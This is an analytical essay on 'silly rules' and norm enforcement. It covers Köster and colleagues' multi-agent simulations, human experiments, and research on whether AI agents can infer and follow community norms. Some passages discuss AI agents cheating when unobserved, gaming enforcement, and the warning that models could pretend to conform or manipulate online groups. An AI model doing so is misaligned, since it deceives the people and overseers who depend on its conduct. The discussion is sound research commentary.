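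The reward could stand for the satisfaction of putting a wrongdoer in their place, but *Human and nonhuman norms* notes considerable disagreement about whether people outside economic games punish at their own expense. If the reward stood for money, the model would miss something important about how people respond to paid punishers. In an experiment in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025), one player had $20 and could either keep it or split it equally with another. A third player could then take some of the first player's money. When the third player received a bonus for doing this, people shared less than when there was no punisher at all.

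Part of the problem may be that paid punishers are less trustworthy. In a repeated version of the game, paid punishers punished selfish players more often than unpaid ones did (72% compared with 51%), but they also punished more of the players who had shared (23% compared with 8%). But when Alam and Rai made sure that selfish players always lost money and generous players never did, people facing a paid punisher still shared less than those facing an unpaid one, and the gap did not close over eight rounds. The gap nearly disappeared when the rules made it impossible to punish someone for sharing.

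Köster and colleagues' payoffs are fairly close to that last arrangement, since an agent loses 20 points for firing at an unmarked one. Their agents also don't take each other's motives into account, whereas a person who suspects that a neighbour punishes for profit may learn nothing about right and wrong from the punishment, however well practised the neighbour is.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed the fixed list of violations, one of these built-in elements. Their agents see a public record of who punished whom, and each trains a classifier to predict what the group will punish. An agent gets a bonus for punishing when its classifier puts the chance of group disapproval at 50% or more, and a penalty for punishing otherwise. They tested this in a world where berries grow faster when most are the same colour,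 so everyone gains if the group agrees on which colour to plant.

Groups of these agents settled on a single berry colour more often than groups of ordinary learners did, and they earned more. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, but some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred, because chance patterns in early punishment had grown into a norm. So agents can develop their own partly arbitrary rules, though Vinitsky and colleagues still had to build in the motive to punish in line with the group.

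When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers keep learning throughout training, the groups' earnings rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once a group has suppressed a behaviour, its members no longer see examples of it and forget how to respond. A silly rule that members kept breaking might preserve that skill without harming the group, but the researchers did not test this.

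How many silly rules would be useful is also an open question. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell (2016) argued for many in *Pervasive Spurious Normativity: The Case for Lots of Silly Rules*, but Köster and colleagues tested only one. Each additional taboo would rule out another food and add more punishment that has no direct benefit. The experiment's results can't show how many taboos it would take for these drawbacks to outweigh the benefits.

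### Do people learn to enforce rules this way?

In Désilets and colleagues' study, people who saw how one norm was enforced applied what they saw to other norms, but on the whole they did not judge the breaches to be any more inappropriate. They seem to have learned something about how to react without changing their views of what is wrong, and the practice explanation depends on the two being separable. But they learned it by watching rather than by practising, and the study only had them choose a reaction, such as "gossip", from a list of four, which takes no skill.

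This matters because Köster and colleagues intend their beam to represent criticism and mockery as well as physical punishment, and they mention that even a raised eyebrow can make someone feel shame. Raising an eyebrow is much easier to learn than chasing and shooting a moving target. People probably need less practice to deliver subtler punishments, although they may still need experience to judge when punishment is warranted.

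Children may also learn in a different order from the simulated agents, which learn to comply only after others have learned to punish. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, children's early enforcement builds on early compliance. They grow used to the behaviour that adults approve of, and unfamiliar behaviour then makes them uncomfortable and less friendly towards whoever does it. But a child is born into a group whose adults already punish, so the simulation may be a better model of how a whole group starts enforcing rules than of how a newcomer joins in.

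Newcomers can also learn norms in quicker ways than through punishment. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes artificial agents that assume the others share some set of norms and infer those norms from their behaviour. If everyone walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land, there is probably a rule against taking them. These agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error, and they passed their norms on as old members "died" and new ones arrived. Where learners can do this, practice in punishing matters less. In a related task in *NormGym* (2026), newcomers have to infer a hidden norm from both behaviour and public sanctions.

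People can also tell each other not to eat the berries. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, studied what happens to such advice as it passes from person to person. They told American adults about an island where "Glerks" should not eat purple berries because the berries are poisonous to them, and asked each participant to explain the island to a Glerk child. The next group of participants learned about the island only from these explanations and wrote their own, and so on for four generations. Other versions of the experiment replaced the berries with dangers such as snakes or icy rivers.

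The reasons gradually dropped out, leaving bare instructions such as "Don't eat the purple berries". People who received a bare instruction tended to take it as a rule. On a six-point scale, average agreement that the action was forbidden rose from 3.48 among people who read the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks are punished for doing it rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

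Two further versions produced something close to silly rules. In one, Glerks found the berries "icky", and later generations came to think that eating them was forbidden and even unsafe. In the other, the berries were dangerous only to a different group, the Hibbles, but participants increasingly thought that *Glerks* were forbidden to eat them. Participants were only making judgments about imaginary creatures, and nobody punished anyone, but the results show how a group could end up with a pointless prohibition without gaining anything from it.

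### Other explanations of silly rules

Köster and colleagues discuss this kind of by-product explanation, in which people inherit many customs, can't tell which ones matter, and keep them all. They also discuss the theory that silly rules are low-effort signals of group membership, which help people find others they can cooperate with. They accept that both explanations are probably partly right, but argue that a society would do better with few such rules, since enforcing and following them takes effort. They think a more fundamental explanation is needed for why there are so many.

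That argument is not very strong. People who can't tell useful rules from useless ones can't easily discard the useless ones, however many there are. The cooks who add ash to their maize would take a serious risk if they dropped every custom they couldn't explain.

Punishment may also be enough to keep a silly rule going. If people punish whatever their group treats as wrong, each member has a reason to comply, whatever the rule is. *Reading the Room* (2026) cites a 2001 model by Henrich and Boyd to support the claim that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that the way norms arise and persist puts little constraint on their content. On this view, silly rules can persist without benefiting the group. *Reading the Room* also describes them as "essential to the stability of the normative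 system". That claim goes well beyond the evidence from Köster and colleagues, whose agents learned to enforce the poison taboo without a silly rule, only more slowly and less reliably.

Köster and colleagues acknowledge that a benefit to the group would not by itself explain why silly rules exist. They say an evolutionary explanation would have to show that this benefit is not outweighed by the advantage individuals gain by not enforcing silly rules. They answer that selection between groups would act on the general habit of punishing whatever the group designates as punishable, which they call *normative infrastructure*, and not on each rule separately. Someone with that habit enforces silly and important rules alike.

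This works if people can't or don't separate the two kinds of rule. In the experiment, agents can't tell them apart by sight because both violations produce the same mark, and an agent that ignored silly violations would gain nothing and miss the 15-point reward for punishing them. Outside the experiment, someone could save effort by ignoring dress code violations and still help protect the group by objecting to theft. The observers in Bone and colleagues' experiment did something similar when they punished selfish investors but hardly punished unusually generous ones.

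## What do AI systems need in order to follow a community's rules, and can they do it yet?

An AI system that joins a group can watch what people punish, but punishment alone does not show which rules protect anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system that treats silly and important rules alike will misjudge how rules vary from place to place. Important rules should differ between groups only when there is a reason, while silly rules can differ without one. If the system learns one town's dress code and speeding rules and expects both to hold equally well in the next town, it will overestimate how likely the dress code is to carry over and underestimate how likely the speeding rules are to do so.

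Such a system will also treat every rule it sees enforced as equally valuable. This does little harm while it can follow them all, but when it can't, it will cut back on all of them evenly, when it should give up the silly ones first. For example, a robot helping to evacuate a care home should skip polite greetings before it skips checking the wheelchair brakes.

A system that ranked rules only by their material effects could sacrifice the wrong one, because someone may mind appearing in public without a headscarf far more than losing a few dollars. The system also needs to account for how much each rule means to people.

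### What happens if AI agents ignore silly rules?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of agents that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars joining human drivers on a highway, would have the same effect as a lower density of silly rules. They leave the question open. An invented example using their model suggests that the answer depends on how people interpret a machine that does nothing.

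Suppose 60% of human bystanders punish violations, and half of all bystanders are AI agents that never react. People who count every bystander see punishment in only 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases, below the 50% needed for membership to be worthwhile. The observed rate falls to 50% when just one in six bystanders is an AI agent.

Suppose that the AI agents ignore silly rules but always enforce important ones. The true enforcement rate for important rules is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 80%, and the group is well worth staying in. But at a silly-rule density of 0.9, someone who pools all observations will estimate the rate as 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 35% and leave.

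If people learn to disregard the AI bystanders, their estimates will centre on 60% again but be based on half as many observations. This does resemble a lower density of silly rules. For a member who starts with the uncertain 1.2:0.8 belief, seeing five human bystanders instead of ten raises the chance of wrongly giving up on the group from about 17% to about 32%.

Making the AI agents enforce silly rules might not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether the rules would then become "reified" and lose some of their value as signals. When a machine objects to every breach, people learn how its developers trained it, but little about what their neighbours would do. If half of all bystanders were such machines, people would see 60% of bystanders enforce the rules even if only 20% of the humans did.

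### Why written values leave gaps

In 2026 Hadfield and her co-authors set out a research agenda for AI agents that work for long periods on general instructions. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) gives an example of such work, a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In the test, an agent has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. It would have to sign contracts, set prices and perhaps hire people, and nobody could tell it in advance what to do in every situation.

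Economists call such instructions an incomplete contract. People fill the gaps with law and custom, but these have gaps too, so groups need classification institutions to settle disputed cases. In her interview with Schmidt Sciences, Hadfield applied this argument to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. She said a constitution makes sense only as part of a constitutional process in which courts decide what it requires and their answers can change.

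In the same interview she described an experiment on how people apply rules. Some participants judged whether an outfit in a picture had short sleeves, while others judged whether it broke a rule against short sleeves. The second group was generally less likely to find a violation than the first was to report short sleeves. An AI system that learned to recognise short sleeves and then applied the rule literally would therefore be stricter than people are.

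In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise a related worry about developers who write values as plain text and rely on a language model to interpret them. They suggest that one result is AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

### Competence and compliance

Hadfield and her co-authors distinguish two things that an agent needs. *Normative competence* is the ability to work out what a community will punish and to act accordingly. In their formal version, an agent doesn't know at first how the community classifies actions or how it punishes them, and it updates its beliefs as it goes. They compare it with an agent that knew all this from the start. The newcomer is competent to within ε if, averaged over the communities it might join,

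value achieved by the informed agent − value achieved by the newcomer ≤ ε.

Suppose the informed agent would earn 100, and a newcomer can discover four of the rules only by breaking each one once, losing 2 each time. No newcomer can then earn more than 92, so ε can't be lower than 8. If the community explained its rules beforehand, ε could be smaller.

A competent agent may still cheat when nobody is looking, because it loses nothing by doing so. *Normative compliance* means keeping to the community's classifications even when a violation would probably go unpunished. Hadfield and her co-authors measure it by *sanction regret*, the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond those in the community's equilibrium, with later acts counting for less. If an agent misdescribes its goods in three sales that nobody will check, its earnings don't fall, but its sanction regret rises by nearly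 three.

The seller in Hadfield and Weingast's model didn't need compliance in this sense, because the threat of a boycott was enough. AI agents may need it because they could find ways to cheat that existing enforcement doesn't catch. The possibility of undetected cheating also makes sanction regret hard to measure outside a simulation, since someone would have to see everything the agent does and know how the community would classify it.

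### A supplier, an official and a jury

Even a competent AI agent needs something to consult when a rule is unclear. Hadfield and her co-authors propose classification institutions for this purpose, which they call *Model Specification Institutions*. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write a specification of acceptable behaviour. Democratic procedures, not AI developers, would determine who sits on them. The institution would then produce labelled examples for training and run an online service to answer agents' questions while they work.

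Suppose an AI agent chooses a large retailer's suppliers based on price, quality and reliability. A local elected official sends a message urging the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. If the retailers' trade association runs a Model Specification Institution whose specification requires members' agents to resist political pressure, the agent can probably apply this rule by itself and keep the supplier.

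If the official instead accuses the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent has to find out whether a court has ruled on the accusation and whether the labour regulations are themselves in dispute. If the complaint is that the supplier insulted a wealthy resident, the official may be defending civility or doing a favour for the rich. A general statement about political pressure doesn't settle either case. The agent would ask the institution, and either a jury or a model that predicts what a jury would say would answer. Real juries would regularly decide some cases to keep the predictions accurate.

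People may care how such an institution reaches its answers. Hadfield told Schmidt Sciences about fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders settle disputes over matters such as a stolen goat. People said they would feel less obliged to help enforce a ruling if the elders had not announced the meeting in all the villages, as their rules require.

An agent also has to recognise which institution a community follows. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Normative Modules*, using language-model agents in a fruit-harvesting game. Institutions in the game announced which ways of harvesting were acceptable, but the other players, whose behaviour the researchers had programmed, did not necessarily obey them. Agents with an added component for reasoning about institutions were quicker to identify the one that the group followed and better at ignoring one that nobody followed.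 This task is easier than the retailer's because the institutions in the game state their rules explicitly.

Model Specification Institutions are still a proposal. If a trade association, a city and a state each had one, these institutions might give conflicting answers about the same supplier. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model, by contrast, could coordinate only because they shared a single classification.

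### The case for fixed rules

Written specifications have changed since Hadfield criticised them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that explains the reasons for its principles and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. A model that understands why a principle exists has some basis for applying it to situations the writers did not foresee, which partly answers the objection that written values are incomplete. The constitution is also public and general, as Hadfield and Weingast think a classification institution should be. It does less well on openness, because Anthropic decides what it says.

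Others, including the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, have called for AI agents that follow the law. Legislatures and courts already have procedures for changing rules and settling disputes, and arguably more authority to do so than a company or a trade association. Hadfield and her co-authors think both approaches are worth pursuing and object only to relying on them alone. That seems right, but incomplete fixed rules can still be useful as a minimum.

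They are most useful where a community's norms are bad. The formal definitions of competence and compliance don't require the norms to be fair. If a town punishes people for trading with a minority, a competent agent will learn to avoid the minority's shops, and an agent that keeps buying from them will add to its sanction regret. Hadfield and her co-authors have democratic societies in mind, where national law can override local custom. But the agent's good behaviour then depends on ranking national law above the norms that the people around it enforce.

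Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent values in a more structured way, so that the systems can distinguish what people would endorse on reflection from social pressure and passing fads. This might help an agent recognise a bad norm, but they acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical.

### Should AI agents punish anyone?

Hadfield and her co-authors want AI agents to help enforce rules, for example by refusing to do business with a company that flouts the law. If an AI purchasing agent took buyer B's place in Hadfield and Weingast's model and never joined a boycott, buyer A alone could not deter the seller.

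There are also good reasons to hesitate. Human buyers judge a case separately, and some of them will get it right. But if thousands of firms used the same model and it misread a rule, a supplier could lose most of its customers at once, even if it had done nothing worse than attract accusations on social media. Punishment by a company's machine might also backfire, as paid punishment did in Alam and Rai's experiment. And the more agents enforce a classification automatically, the more power it gives to whoever controls it.

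One way to limit these risks is to tie punishment to a public record. Hadfield proposes that governments register AI agents and that the law require anyone who deals with an agent to check its registration. An agent that broke the rules could lose its registration and therefore its trading partners. This works much like a boycott, except that the firms taking part don't have to judge the case themselves. But the scheme relies on the state to make them take part, and it covers only misconduct by AI agents.

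In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) also propose assigning enforcement explicitly, using a "governance graph" that defines who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized and how to review the evidence. They doubt that training alone can stop a capable agent from treating its principles as optional. Their approach requires less trust in the agent, but someone has to write each norm into the system, which would be difficult for the many unwritten rules Hadfield has in mind.

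### Can language models find a hidden rule?

Andrea Wynn, Hadfield and colleagues tested this in *Reading the Room*. They placed Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, as a newcomer in an artificial community and gave it difficult multiple-choice questions. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano shared their reasoning with it only if its last message followed a hidden rule, and otherwise replied "No response." The experiment used 48 of these rules, all silly, such as including a star emoji, writing exactly three paragraphs or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Over 50 questions, the newcomer moved from watching the others to taking part.

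When the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates, its accuracy stayed below 0.3. Both it and a version that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rarely followed the rule. The prompts in this condition never mentioned a hidden rule. They told the newcomer to engage in reasoned debate, and to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others avoided it. A person who was repeatedly met with silence might well suspect a breach of etiquette, so the models' failure to look for one is a shortcoming. But it doesn't show that they couldn't have found the rule if they had looked.

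Wynn and colleagues then added normative modules, in which a second model edited the newcomer's messages to fit the community's norms. They tested four designs with three models. On average, the messages followed the rule 69% of the time with Google's Gemma 4 31B, 36% with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 Nano. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026.

The simplest design was also the most successful, averaging 61%. The model had to make each message consistent with the patterns in earlier conversations, but was never asked to identify a rule. Another design wrote the rule down before applying it, which worked 63% of the time with Gemma 4 but only 6% with Qwen3. A more elaborate design tracked what each community member seemed to believe about the rule. In a smaller test with Qwen3, it succeeded 20% of the time, and extra layers of reasoning about beliefs raised this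 to 21% at most.

Success also depended on the kind of rule. It averaged 61% for rules that required only a small insertion, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, and 17% for rules that required an exact count. Some of these failures probably reflect trouble with counting, not with finding the rule. Others are harder to explain. With the simplest design, Qwen3 learned to begin its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but with "zorbax" only 2%. With another design, it never produced a required star emoji, perhaps because the editing prompt specified plain text with no special characters.

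The researchers also gave individual members of the community quirks that nobody enforced. Models that followed the rule more often also copied more of the quirks. In one case, the module correctly identified the rule, which was to include a lightning bolt, but also inferred that every message needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Designs that took punishment into account still copied quirks, though somewhat less.

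In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Joel Leibo and colleagues reject models like Hadfield and Weingast's, in which people weigh the expected costs and benefits of their actions. They think people mostly continue familiar patterns, much as a language model does, by asking what someone like them would do in their situation. The copied quirks show how continuing patterns can go wrong when a newcomer doesn't distinguish the patterns people enforce from those they merely display. But Leibo and colleagues are describing adults who already know their culture, whereas Wynn and colleagues deliberately chose rules that models were unlikely to have seen in training. An AI agent in an ordinary office would already know many of the norms and might do better.

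Copying everything is also a reasonable strategy when it has no downside, and children often do it, but they copy less when the unnecessary actions have a downside. To give copying a downside, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other members wordy quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. The performance of Gemma 4, the strongest of the module models, fell by more than half, both at answering the questions and at following the rule.

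These experiments test whether models can distinguish enforced behaviour from unenforced behaviour, but not whether they can distinguish silly rules from important ones, because none of the rules protected anyone. To test for the mistakes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned about, researchers would need to add a rule that prevents harm to another agent and make it impossible to follow both that rule and a silly one.

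The experiments don't test compliance either, since the community checks every message the newcomer sends it. A model that followed the rule only to get the answers would score as well as one that would follow it even when no one was checking. Wynn and colleagues warn that models able to learn unspoken conventions could also use them to manipulate online groups or pretend to conform.
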